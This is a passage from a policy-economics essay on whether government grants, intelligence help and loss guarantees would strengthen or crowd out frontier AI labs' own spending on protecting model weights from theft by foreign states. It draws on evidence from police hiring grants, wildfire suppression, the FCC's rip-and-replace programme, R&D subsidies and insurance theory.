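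Intelligence can also make the lab's spending more effective. A lab that knows which weaknesses foreign agencies are exploiting can fix those first, which in the model means a lower *k*. If *k* falls by half, to $0.1 billion, the lab's spending drops from $782 million to $461 million, but the chance of theft also halves.

The same kind of help can also lead a lab that spends nothing on security to start spending its own money. An intelligence service that steals a model in secret and never sells access to it may cost the lab far less than a commercial thief would. Suppose the lab would lose $5 billion, the chance of theft is 20 per cent, and defence against such an attacker is expensive, with *k* at $1.2 billion. The first dollar of security would save the lab 83 cents on average, so the lab would buy none. If government advice and testing cut *k* to $0.5 billion, the first dollar would save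 $2. The lab would then spend about $347 million a year, which would halve the chance of theft.

*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) gives another reason why information might increase private spending. A company that is unsure whether a security measure is worth the cost often waits to find out. Learning what others know about attacks reduces that uncertainty, so the company may buy the measure sooner.

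The same project, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, also surveyed senior executives, whose answers suggest the opposite. They rated cost sharing, direct grants and tax incentives as the best ways to get their firms to spend more on cybersecurity, and said information sharing, technical assistance and faster security clearances would do little. The answers are weak evidence, since executives have an obvious reason to favour cash and can welcome a grant that doesn't change what their company buys. But they are a reason to doubt that intelligence briefings alone would persuade labs to start paying for defence against states.

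Gordon and colleagues also found that companies don't closely follow the model. In their case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, firms sharply increased their security spending right after a serious breach. A lab that spends in reaction to breaches might not cut its budget when public help arrives. But if that help prevented the lab's first serious theft, it would also prevent the spending increase that the theft would have triggered.

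### Layers of defence

How a thief gets in can affect whether public protection replaces private protection or encourages it. Suppose a foreign intelligence service is certain to try to steal the weights. The lab's network controls would stop it 90 per cent of the time, and the lab could pay to raise this to 91 per cent. The government offers to improve staff vetting so that it catches 90 per cent of the service's recruits instead of 50 per cent.

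If the thief needs both an insider and a way through the network, the better vetting makes the lab's upgrade less valuable. With the old vetting, the upgrade would cut the chance of theft by half a percentage point and save the lab $250 million in expected losses. With the new vetting, it would save only $50 million, because the vetting would usually have caught the insider already. A lab that would have bought the upgrade for $200 million would no longer buy it.

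If the thief can steal the weights through either a recruit or a network intrusion, and tries both, the result is the opposite. Stopping the intrusion does little good when a recruit is likely to carry the weights out anyway. Better vetting therefore raises the value of the upgrade from $250 million to $450 million, and a lab that would have refused to pay $300 million for it now agrees.

Labs have some defences that form successive barriers to the same theft and others that guard separate routes. Anthropic's rule that two people must approve access to the weights and its limit on how fast data can leave are of the first kind. Bribery, leaking signals and armed break-ins are closer to separate routes. Public money to guard a route that the lab has neglected is therefore more likely to encourage private spending than money for another barrier on a route it already guards.

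Gordon and colleagues modelled a government that can check, and so require, only some kinds of security. The regulator makes a company spend more on one kind, and the company then decides what to spend on the rest. If the two kinds reinforce each other, the company's overall security always improves. If they compete, the company cuts the kind that the regulator can't check, and its overall security can rise or fall. For the example risk curves, the company cut its other spending, but by too little to cancel the improvement.

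The risk is greater when the company won't increase its security budget. If it was already dividing the money well, any rule that makes it move money from one protection to another leaves it less secure. Public help that comes with conditions, such as the standards Feith would ask of labs, could have this effect. A lab with a fixed budget could meet a requirement for more monitoring by spending less on finding flaws in its software. The condition can still help if the lab was dividing its money badly, but then the government has to know better than the lab where the gaps are.

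### Reducing the harm instead of the risk

These examples all concern the chance of a theft, but a government could also pay to make a theft less harmful. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) take a distinction they credit to the economists Ehrlich and Becker (1972) and apply it to whole countries. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, while self-insurance makes it smaller. For a lab, self-insurance might mean designing a model so that a stolen copy runs only on special hardware.

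The lab's response can also cancel this kind of help. Suppose publicly funded research halved the harm from a theft, both for the lab and for everyone else. The lab would have only $25 billion to lose, so it would cut its security spending by $139 million, and the chance of theft would double to 0.8 per cent. Expected harm would remain at $2 billion a year, and the only gain would be the money the lab saved.

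Protecting other people directly avoids this problem. If the government paid hospitals and power companies to harden their systems against a stolen model, and this halved the external harm to $225 billion, the lab's own loss would still be $50 billion, so it would spend as much on security as before. Expected harm would fall from $2 billion to $1.1 billion. A loss guarantee does the opposite, because it lowers the lab's loss but not anyone else's.

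### When there are several labs

A foreign state that wants an American frontier model may need to steal only one. If several labs have models of similar quality, the sensible target is the least protected lab.

Suppose a thief has a 0.4 per cent chance of success at each of two such labs, and attacks whichever is weaker. Adding $461 million of security at one lab would cut its risk to 0.04 per cent, but the country would be no safer, because the thief would attack the other lab and still succeed 0.4 per cent of the time. Dividing the same sum equally would cut the chance to about 0.13 per cent at both labs. These figures assume that neither lab cuts its own spending in response, and that the thief doesn't care which model it gets. A state that wanted the best model might still attack a well-protected lab that was far ahead.

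Protecting one lab can lead another to spend more, because the second lab is now the easier target. Some of this spending only diverts attacks to other labs. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) cites work showing that companies spend too much on security when their protection harms others in this way, and too little when it helps others. The government may still welcome the extra spending, since it improves security at the weakest lab.

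Security at one lab can also protect the others. La notes that hackers use weakly protected networks as stepping stones to better-protected ones. Labs share suppliers, and an intruder who breaks into one lab may find passwords or methods that work at another. If public money secures the weaker lab, the others face less risk and have less reason to spend. Public money then crowds out spending at labs that received none of it, and a government that checked only the budgets of the labs it paid would miss this.

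Lelarge and Bolot (2008) show in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* that the effect can depend on how good the protection is. They modelled a large network of computers whose owners decide whether to pay for defence against viruses that spread between machines. When the defence protects a machine completely, each new buyer makes the network safer and gives the remaining owners less reason to buy. Some owners always buy it, but fewer than would be best for everyone.

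When the defence stops only direct attacks and a machine can still catch a virus from its neighbours, either all owners buy it or none do, because it is of little use while the neighbours remain infected. When the defence also stops some infections from neighbours, Lelarge and Bolot found that improving it at the same price can reduce the number of people who use it, because some start to rely on their neighbours' protection instead. Their results show how labs might react but not how strongly, because a few labs under deliberate attack by an intelligence agency are very different from a large network exposed to viruses.

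Public money is most promising in the all-or-nothing case. Kunreuther and Heal developed this case in *Interdependent Security* (2003) from the example of airline baggage, where an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline. They found that for a wide range of costs and risks, identical companies have two stable outcomes, in which either all of them invest in protection or none does. An earlier version of the paper (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) groups computer security with the airline case but treats protection against theft as a problem with a different structure. Theft of model weights has features of both problems.

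In a hypothetical case, two labs each face a 2 per cent chance of a direct theft that would cost the lab $50 billion, and each can remove that risk for $0.9 billion. A lab that stays unprotected also creates a 20 per cent chance that a thief reaches the other lab through it.

- If the other lab is protected, paying for protection saves a lab $1 billion in expected losses, so it pays.
- If the other lab is unprotected, paying saves only $0.8 billion, because one time in five the thief would have got in through the other lab anyway. It doesn't pay.

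Two unprotected labs would each wait for the other to buy protection. A subsidy of slightly more than $0.1 billion, conditional on the purchase, would be enough to persuade one of them to buy. The other would then find it worthwhile to pay the full $0.9 billion itself. The government would get $1.8 billion of security for slightly more than $0.1 billion, compared with 30 cents per dollar for the 50 per cent match to a single lab.

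A lab gains less from protecting itself when more of its neighbours are unprotected. With four unprotected neighbours, each adding its own 20 per cent chance of a break-in, the same protection would be worth only about $410 million to a lab. The government might then have to pay several labs before the rest invested. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows how to find the smallest group whose protection would lead everyone else to invest, and proves that this group is also the cheapest.

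Such a large return depends on how closely the labs' security is linked. If the chance of a thief getting from one lab to the other were 1 per cent instead of 20, the subsidy would tip the labs into buying protection only if it cost between $0.99 billion and $1 billion. Below that range, both labs would buy protection without help, and above it, neither would buy protection even if the other did.

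## Evidence from subsidised security and research

Depending on its assumptions, the theory above puts the security gained from each public dollar between nothing and almost $18. Evidence from other fields helps narrow that range. Governments have paid for police officers, firefighting, port security, the removal of Chinese telecoms equipment and a great deal of industrial research, and economists have measured how some of the recipients responded. None of the recipients was much like a frontier lab, so each result needs adjusting before it is applied to one.

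### Police hiring grants

Economists have measured displacement most directly in American police forces. Under a 1994 law, the Justice Department's Office of Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) gives grants to cities that hire more officers. The original hiring grants paid 75 per cent of a new officer's salary for three years, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The city paid the rest and had to promise not to use the grant in place of its own money.

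A city that promises to use a grant for extra police can break that promise unnoticed, for example by hiring 100 officers with the grant while leaving 30 other posts vacant. Evans and Owens (2007), in *COPS and Crime*, looked for this in data on about 2,000 cities and towns from 1990 to 2001 and found that police forces grew by about 70 officers for every 100 that the grants were meant to add.

Suppose 100 new officers cost $6 million a year, of which the federal government pays $4.5 million. If the force grows by only 70 officers, total police spending rises by $4.2 million, or 93 cents for each federal dollar. If all 100 officers had been extra, each federal dollar would have added $1.33, because the city would have put in its own share. Either way, the cities kept most of their own money in policing. Economists often find this when one level of government gives money to another, and call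 it the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it lands.

In 1999 the Justice Department's inspector general reported signs that 41 per cent of the roughly 150 recipients it had examined were using federal money in place of local money. The inspector general's office had chosen many of them because they looked risky, so the share among all recipients was probably lower. The figure also counts cities that displaced at least some spending, rather than the dollars displaced, so it is consistent with Evans and Owens's estimate.

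Grants may also change who a city thinks should pay. A critic of the programme told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Boston had accepted millions of dollars in hiring grants during the 1990s, and that its mayor later blamed thin police staffing on a lack of federal money. This is an opponent's account of one city, but the same thing could happen at a lab that lets its own testing team shrink while the government provides free tests.

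Unlike most studies of security grants, the police studies also measure results, because police forces count crimes. The Department of Justice, which runs the programme, cites Evans and Owens's finding that four of seven major types of crime fell after cities received the grants. It also cites work at Princeton that linked each extra federally funded officer to 2.9 fewer violent crimes and about 16 fewer property crimes per 10,000 residents in the following year. So the grants improved safety somewhat, even though part of the money replaced local spending.

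Police officers resemble a lab's ordinary security, which the lab would buy without a subsidy to keep out criminals. A lab would probably replace more of its own spending with the subsidy than a city does. A mayor who cuts the police budget after winning a federal grant has to explain it to voters, while a lab's managers can move money from security to computing without telling anyone outside the company. The COPS grants also paid for new officers, whom an auditor can count. It is harder to tell whether a lab would have hired a security engineer without the subsidy.

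### Ports and local computer networks

Other security grants more closely resemble what a lab would receive, but the evidence from them is much weaker. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government paid ports, including private terminal operators, for fences, cameras and patrol boats. The Homeland Security inspector general's *Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2005) found that, by September 2004, recipients had spent only 21 per cent of the $515 million awarded by the end of 2003. The review also raised the question of whether federal money should pay for private companies' projects.

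The slow spending shows that an award can take years to turn into protection. A company may put off buying the same protection itself in the meantime, though the slow spending does not show that the ports cut their own budgets.

In 2021 Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. Recipients had to contribute a share that rose from 10 per cent of the cost in the first year to 40 per cent in the fourth, and could not use the money in place of their own. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2025 that the first $172 million had gone to 33 states and territories for 839 projects. It described the projects and asked officials what they thought of the programme, but did not estimate what the recipients would have spent without the grants, so its report does not show how many of the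 projects would have gone ahead anyway.

### Firefighting and houses in risky places

Federal firefighting is closer to the help in kind that Nevo and Feith propose. Between 1985 and 2017, federal agencies spent about $43 billion fighting wildfires, mostly in western states, according to NBER's *Building in Wildland-Urban Interface Areas Boosts Wildfire Costs* (2020). A large share of the money goes to protecting private houses near public land. The agencies bill neither the owners nor the local authorities that allow people to build there.

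Baylis and Boomhower (2023), in *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States*, estimated how much this protection is worth to each house. They used firefighting records to estimate how much more the government spends on a fire when homes are nearby, then combined this with the chance of future fires across the western United States. In the most dangerous places, the subsidy can exceed 20 per cent of a home's value. It rises with the fire hazard and falls where houses stand close together, since one crew can defend several at once.

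They estimated the size of the subsidy. How many people built in a dangerous place because of it is harder to measure, since someone who wants a house in the forest might have built there even if they had to pay for the firefighting. The title of their 2019 working paper includes "moral hazard" but the title of the published article does not, which fairly reflects what they could measure directly.

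Free counterintelligence for labs would similarly be worth most to the lab whose models attracted the most determined thieves, and that lab would have less reason to consider the cost of guarding a new model before training it. The finding on density is more encouraging for Nevo's data centres. If several labs shared one fortified site, the cost of protecting each should fall, much as it does for neighbouring houses.

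The comparison has limits. Unlike a fire, a foreign intelligence service can choose the most valuable target. Homeowners also decide to build only once, but a lab sets its security spending every year and can cut it soon after the government starts to help.

### Paying carriers to remove Chinese equipment

The nearest precedent for paying companies to defend against a foreign state is a programme that the telecoms industry calls "rip and replace". Under a 2019 act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reimburses carriers for removing, destroying and replacing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. As with the theft of model weights, much of the potential harm falls on people outside the company. For example, a rural carrier would lose little if a foreign state used its network to spy on a nearby military base.

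Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, far less than the $4.98 billion in costs that the FCC went on to approve. In July 2022 the FCC allocated carriers with up to two million customers 39.5 per cent of their approved costs, and had nothing left for the one larger applicant. Congress did not let the agency borrow the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. The smaller carriers got their full allocations the following spring, almost three years after the FCC had approved their plans. By June 2026 carriers had certified that the equipment was gone for 53 of the 126 smaller-carrier projects, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

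#### How much the shortage of money mattered

Carriers must report their progress every 90 days. The table shows the first three rounds of reports, as summarised in the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Second Report* (2023). At that stage the carriers expected to get back about 40 cents for each dollar of approved cost.

| Date of update | Finished | Under way | Not started | Called lack of money an obstacle | Would not start without more money |
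|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2% | 83% | 15% | About half | 2% |
| January 2023 | 10% | 84% | 6% | 31% | 4% |
| April 2023 | 13% | 85% | 2% | 39% | 1% |

Very few carriers refused to start the work, but many that started did not finish. In April 2024 the agency's chairwoman told Congress in a letter that nearly 40 per cent of participants said they could not complete the work without more federal money (FCC (2024)). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the share had risen to half by November.

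Carriers had a reason to say this, because the FCC was using their answers to ask Congress for more money for them. The payment records suggest that money was only part of the problem. By June 2024 the agency had paid out $693 million, little more than a third of the original $1.9 billion, and carriers had finished 14 of the 126 projects, according to Inside Towers' *Nearly 40 Percent of ‘Rip & Replace’ Recipients Need More Money*. By May 2026, a year after full funding arrived, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, still less than Congress had originally provided.

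The funding shortage could still have held carriers back before the fund ran out. A carrier with enough money for 40 per cent of a new network may not be able to start removing the old one, and mixing old and new equipment can cause faults. The FCC also reimburses costs only after a carrier has incurred them. Carriers still faced other obstacles after full funding. In the spring of 2026, 35 per cent reported trouble getting equipment, 15 per cent a shortage of workers and 11 per cent problems with permits or access to sites.

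Checking the claims also took time. Carriers had submitted 57,743 by May 2026. An industry speaker on a podcast from CoBank, a lender to rural businesses, complained that the accountants' questions about each invoice had put carriers "underwater". With these checks in place, the FCC judged fewer than one payment in a thousand to be improper.

#### Whether carriers waited to be paid

A subsidy can displace private spending before the government has paid anyone. Suppose a lab is about to buy a $200 million security upgrade, and delaying it by a year would cost the lab $60 million in expected losses. The lab then hears that the government may pay for such upgrades next year, but only at labs that do not yet have them. If the lab puts the chance at 50 per cent, waiting saves it $100 million on average and costs it $60 million, so it waits. If the lab bears only a tenth of the harm from a theft,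 the delay also costs everyone else $540 million in expected losses.

The carriers faced this kind of choice for several years. The FCC first proposed acting against the equipment in April 2018, but carriers did not know until December 2020 whether they could claim the cost of replacing it early. When the agency settled the question, CCA (2020), an association of smaller carriers, welcomed the news that its members "now can begin without jeopardizing their eligibility for reimbursement", which implies that some had held back for fear of losing the money. In the summer of 2021 about 50 carriers were still waiting for funds and for guidance on what to remove, according to Public Radio Tulsa.

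Carriers had reasons to delay other than holding out for payment. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip-and-Replace Firms Struggling with Funding, Supply Chain Delays* (2023) reported that small carriers had trouble even getting loans for the work. It also makes sense to wait for a list of banned equipment before replacing any. Some carriers started early, without knowing whether anyone would reimburse them.

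The FCC tried to remove the reason to wait by agreeing to repay reasonable costs going back to April 2018. In the example above, the lab would then be as likely to get its $200 million back if it bought the upgrade now as if it waited. But paying for work already done buys no new security, so a government that promises to repay early movers is certain to displace some private spending. It accepts this to prevent a delay that might do more harm.

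The programme's deadlines gave carriers another reason to go slowly. A carrier had to file its first claim within a year of approval or lose its allocation, but its one-year deadline for removing the equipment started only when the first payment arrived. With about two weeks left to file, carriers had made claims for 86 of the 126 projects, and by October 2023 they had made claims for 122. Some of the late filers may have been slow with paperwork, but filing late also gave a carrier more time to remove the equipment.

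The rules on eligible equipment also became more generous. The FCC's 2020 rules covered equipment that carriers had obtained before 14 August 2018, the day after a defence law named Huawei and ZTE as security concerns. The agency's current guidance, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2026), sets the cutoff at 30 June 2020. A carrier that kept buying Huawei equipment for almost two years after that law can therefore have the public pay to replace it. If labs expect similar generosity, they have less reason to avoid a cheap but insecure data centre or supplier.

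In December 2026 labs are roughly where the carriers were in 2019: they have heard several proposals for public money and a few official promises of help, but don't know who will qualify or for what. No lab is known to have delayed a security purchase to wait for public money. But the tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, which requires a developer to spend more than in the previous year, would give a lab a reason to hold spending down in the year before the credit began.

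#### How closely carriers resemble labs

Most of the carriers are small companies with few customers, and many could not have paid for a new network. Most of the work therefore probably would not have happened without the subsidy, but the programme has no comparison group to confirm this. The subsidy also displaces some private spending. The FCC pays carriers with ageing third-generation networks to install upgradeable fourth-generation equipment, because manufacturers no longer make third-generation equipment. Those carriers would have had to modernise at some point, so the public has partly paid for a purchase they would have made later.

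The larger applicant is a better comparison for a lab. Level 3 Communications, which belongs to the telecoms group Lumen, got no money in 2022. In April 2025 the FCC offered it about 30 per cent of its approved costs. The first payment did not come until May 2026, so the company has until May 2027 to finish the work. The case shows that when a deadline depends on payment, a well-resourced company can go years without a deadline, though we cannot tell whether Level 3 would have acted sooner if it had never expected to be paid.

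Rip and replace is also simpler than securing a lab. The carrier removes listed equipment once, and an inspector can check that it is gone. A lab has to keep adapting as attackers change their methods, so the government cannot tie payment to a final certificate that the work is complete.

### Research grants

Economists have far more evidence on research subsidies than on security grants. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 35 years of evidence on research subsidies and reached no firm answer. About a third of the 33 results it compared suggested that public money replaced private research. Nine of the 19 studies of individual firms found replacement, compared with 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

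Part of the gap may be real, since a firm that wins a grant can cut its own spending while its rivals spend more to keep up. Some of it may also be an illusion, because governments and companies both put more money into a technology when it becomes promising, and national figures can then make it look as if the public money caused the private spending.

Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The Effectiveness of R&D Subsidies*, combined the results of 52 firm-level studies published since 2000 and corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. On average, the subsidies did not crowd out private research, but they did not attract much extra private money either, so a public dollar added roughly a dollar to total research spending.

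That is much better than the zero the model in the previous section gives for a block grant. One reason is that research projects don't substitute for each other as successive barriers to the same theft do. If the government pays for a new battery design, the company's work on engines is still worth as much as before. The average from research grants is therefore probably too high for ordinary lab security. It is a better guide for the research that Nevo wants federal agencies to fund, such as tamper-resistant hardware.

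#### Why small firms respond more

A company short of cash may be unable to finance a good project because outside investors cannot judge whether the idea will work. Suppose a start-up has $1 million, needs $1.5 million for a project, and cannot borrow the rest. A grant of $500,000 lets it start the project and spend its own $1 million, so each public dollar adds $3 of research. A large company would have paid for the same project without a grant, so the $500,000 would replace its own money and add no research.

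In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied small companies that applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. The department ranks applicants and funds those above a cut-off, so Howell compared firms just above it with firms just below, which should otherwise be similar. An early grant of about $150,000 nearly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. The effect was largest for firms that had the most trouble raising money. They seem to have used the grant to build prototypes, which showed investors that the technology worked. A later grant of about $1 million did much less, which suggests that more money is not always better once a firm has got past its first obstacle.

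*Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) examines a programme in which a regional government in northern Italy scored companies' research proposals and paid part of the cost of those that passed. The grants had no clear effect on investment overall. Small firms raised their investment by about as much as they received, while larger firms did not raise theirs.

Frontier labs mostly resemble the large firms. They lose money in some quarters, as start-ups do, but Anthropic, at least, can already afford most of the ordinary security it wants. A grant to such a lab adds little unless the lab has to spend the money on something it would not otherwise have bought.

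A start-up that develops secure chips for labs, or software that checks their data centres for tampering, may have a sound product but no way to pay for a prototype. Howell's results suggest that a small early grant to such a firm would add more than the same grant to a lab. Labs would still benefit because they could buy the finished product, as could every other company that has to defend itself against a foreign state.

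#### Defence research

The evidence on defence research is a partial exception to the pattern for large firms. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied industries across rich countries and individual firms in France. They used changes in defence research budgets, which mostly follow political and military events, to separate the effect of public money from the effect of a technology's promise. When government research funding in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies' own research spending there rose by roughly 5 per cent.

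The dollar effect depends on how much each side was already spending. If the government and companies each spend $1 billion, an extra $100 million of public money leads to about $50 million more private spending. Defence contracts can pay for laboratories and skills that a company then uses for commercial products, which gives it a reason to do more research of its own.

A chip-maker that wins a contract to develop tamper-resistant hardware could respond this way, since it might sell the hardware to banks and cloud companies. A lab has less reason to, because it does not sell its security separately.

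Spending may also rise by more than the amount of work done. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of the federal money for research goes into higher pay for scientists, because a country cannot train more of them quickly. He estimated that ignoring this could make research policy look 30 to 50 per cent more effective than it is. Moretti and colleagues found that employment in research rose as well as pay, so the problem is not universal. But few people know how to defend a company against a leading intelligence service. If public money led labs to bid against each other for the same few hundred experts, security budgets could rise with little change in security.

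### Who gets the money, and what the studies measure

In nearly all of these programmes, recipients differ from non-recipients before they get any money. Companies apply for research grants when they already have a project in mind, and cities may apply for police grants because crime is rising. Simply comparing recipients with non-recipients mixes the effect of the money with the reasons for seeking it. For this reason, the most trustworthy studies compare applicants on either side of a funding cut-off. Cook, Kapustin and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of COPS Office Funding on Sworn Force Levels*, applied this method to police hiring grants, as Howell did to energy research.

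Nobody can do the same for frontier labs, because there are only a handful of them. The help offered in Trump's June memorandum is also for "willing" companies, and the first labs to accept it may be those that already take foreign spies most seriously. If their security then improves, some of the improvement would probably have happened without the help.

Most of the studies measure money rather than safety, which is a harder problem. Even the rip-and-replace programme, which checks for a physical result, measures only whether the equipment has gone. Some carriers struggle to prove that it has. One Utah company admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment and paid $11,000 to settle, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Removing the equipment also removes only one possible route for attackers. In late 2024 American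 officials disclosed that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the country's largest carriers, and it had not needed Huawei equipment to do so.

The number of known thefts would be a poor measure of whether a grant improved a lab's security, because thefts of weights should be rare and a competent intelligence service would try to keep them secret. Repeated test attacks would be a better measure. If the same skilled team needed three weeks to reach a lab's weights before the grant and still needed three weeks a year later, the money had probably bought little protection against that kind of attacker, regardless of how the lab's budget had changed.

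In the data, subsidies seldom displace the recipient's own spending dollar for dollar, as the simplest model predicts they will. Cities kept most of their own money in policing even when they could have moved it. But frontier labs differ from the recipients that cut their own spending least, which were governments answerable to voters or small firms short of cash. A lab that receives an unconditional grant is likely to cut its own spending on ordinary security by more than the cities cut theirs on policing. Displacement should be lower for research into defences that no lab yet has, especially when the money goes to smaller suppliers.

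## How covering a lab's losses would change its precautions

A loss guarantee, which pays after a theft, gives a lab worse incentives than grants and matching subsidies, which pay for protection beforehand. A guarantee reduces security, because a lab with less to lose from a theft has less reason to pay to prevent one. In the spending model above, a block grant at worst adds no security.

If the government promises to cover half of the $50 billion a theft would cost the lab, the lab cuts its security spending to $644 million a year and the chance of theft doubles to 0.8 per cent, as in the earlier example where research halved the harm from a theft. Unlike in that example, each theft does as much harm to other people as before, so their average losses double too. The chance of theft doubles each time the lab's share of the loss halves, until the lab stops spending on security.

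| Share of the lab's loss covered | Lab spends ($bn a year) | Chance of theft | Average public payout ($bn a year) | Average harm to others ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.782 | 0.4% | 0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.644 | 0.8% | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 0.322 | 4% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 98% | 0 | 20% | 9.8 | 90 |

A guarantee covering half the loss would cost the government an average of $200 million a year, though it can look cheap because the government pays nothing until a theft happens. For about the same money, the 25 per cent match described earlier would cut the chance of theft to 0.3 per cent.

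### Why insurers leave part of the loss with the customer

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that governments should provide health insurance where private markets had failed to offer it. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that there may be a good reason why private markets don't offer it, because insured people use more medical care than they would pay for themselves, and the extra cost can exceed the benefit of being insured. Pauly's point also applies to AI labs. If no private insurer will cover the theft of a frontier model, it doesn't follow that the government should.

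An insurer can't see how careful its customer is. A lab can show that it has an alarm system, but the insurer doesn't know whether anyone answers the alarms at night. Steven Shavell showed in 1979 that an insurer in this position should cover only part of the loss. If it could observe the customer's care, it could cover the whole loss and base the premium on that care.

Suppose an insurer covers half of the lab's $50 billion loss and expects the lab to keep spending $782 million on security. A fair premium is $100 million a year. If the premium is fixed, the lab can gain $39 million by cutting its security spending to $644 million, because it saves $139 million and adds $100 million to its own expected losses. The cut also doubles the insurer's expected payout. If the insurer notices the cut and raises the premium to $200 million, the lab ends up $61 million worse off, so it has no reason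 to make the cut.

Bengt Holmström showed, also in 1979, that even an imperfect sign of effort can improve a contract if it adds information. The repeated test attacks suggested earlier could give the insurer such a sign.

Insurers can also share losses with the lab through a deductible or coinsurance. With a $10 billion deductible, the lab pays the first $10 billion of any loss, and with 20 per cent coinsurance it pays a fifth of the whole loss. If every theft costs $50 billion, the lab pays $10 billion per theft under either arrangement, and it spends $461 million on security.

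Deductibles and coinsurance give a lab different incentives once a thief has broken in. A lab that has already lost more than its deductible gains nothing by limiting further damage, while a lab with 20% coinsurance still saves 20 cents for every dollar of damage it prevents. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, recommends combining cost-sharing with risk-based premiums and direct inspection. It warns that an insured lab may otherwise favour controls that are easy to display over controls that work, and may take longer to fix a problem after an incident.

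### Losses that no guarantee covers

Under a guarantee, the government can pay for an investigation, new equipment or legal claims after a theft, but it can't restore the lab's customers, reputation or lead over its rivals. It could offer cash for these losses, but nobody could say with confidence how much a six-month lead had been worth.

If these losses made up $30 billion of the $50 billion, a lab with a guarantee covering the rest would still spend $680 million a year. The chance of theft would rise to 0.67 per cent, well below the 20 per cent in the table.

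The losses a lab would suffer from a theft give it less reason to guard against foreign intelligence services than against criminals. An intelligence service might use a stolen copy in secret, which would cost the lab far less than a criminal selling copies.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) makes a similar distinction for accidents in general. Market pressure encourages a company to avoid harming its customers, who can go elsewhere, but it does much less to protect outsiders, such as people living near a chemical plant. Most people a stolen model might hurt are also outsiders, so a lab's fear for its reputation is a poor substitute for making it pay for the harm.

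### When the harm is more than a lab could pay

So far the lab has borne only its own loss. Suppose a court could also make it pay for the $450 billion of harm to others. A lab with unlimited funds would then spend $1.243 billion on security, the best amount for society. But a lab worth $200 billion can't lose more than that. It is judgment-proof beyond that amount, so it spends only $1.060 billion.

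The effect of a guarantee on this lab depends on where the cover begins:

- If the government pays only for harm above $200 billion, the lab's spending doesn't change, because the theft would still ruin it. The victims receive up to $300 billion that they would otherwise never have got.
- If the government pays for everything above $50 billion, the lab has $150 billion less at stake. It cuts its spending to $782 million, and the chance of theft rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent.

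A guarantee therefore does little to weaken a lab's incentive to take precautions, as long as it covers only losses beyond what the lab could pay itself. That threshold rises as the lab grows. If the lab doubled in value to $400 billion and the guarantee still covered losses above $200 billion, theft would be twice as likely as it would be without the guarantee.

Anthropic has acknowledged that it could face losses on this scale. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also said that its present policy might not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance had already failed to pay all of a $1.5 billion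 copyright settlement, which is tiny compared with the losses in these examples.

Trout points to strong evidence of judgment-proofness in studies of environmental damage, and to work by Judson Boomhower on drilling companies which suggests that compulsory insurance can help.

A company's incentive to take care depends on its total value, which can be far more than the cash it holds. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. In that model, a company may take even more care than is efficient if it mainly fears being bankrupted by an accident, but it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict if it mainly fears running out of money. A lab with large losses and enormous computing bills could easily fear running out of money more, particularly if it thinks a rival's next model is more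 likely to ruin it than a thief is.

All this assumes that a lab would have to pay for harm done with a stolen model, which is far from certain when the thief is a foreign state. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, but a rogue model raises different legal questions from a stolen one. If labs aren't liable for harm done with stolen models, a guarantee against claims wouldn't make them less careful, because only their own losses would give them a reason to take precautions.

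### Guarantees that nobody has written down

A lab may take less care because it expects a rescue, even if the government has promised nothing. James Buchanan called the underlying problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. When people know that someone can't bear to leave them in distress, they do less to avoid it. János Kornai found a similar pattern in socialist Hungary, where managers of state-owned companies had little reason to keep costs down because they expected the state to cover any losses. He called this a soft budget constraint.

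In the spending model, a lab that sees a 50 per cent chance of a full rescue spends $644 million on security, the same as a lab with a written guarantee for half its loss. The chance of theft is 0.8 per cent in both cases. The public is worse off without the written guarantee, though, because the lab has paid no premium and agreed to no security conditions.

#### The November 2025 dispute

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* event that the government could help pay for AI chips through "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen". OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of chips and data centres, according to Duffy's *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*. Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

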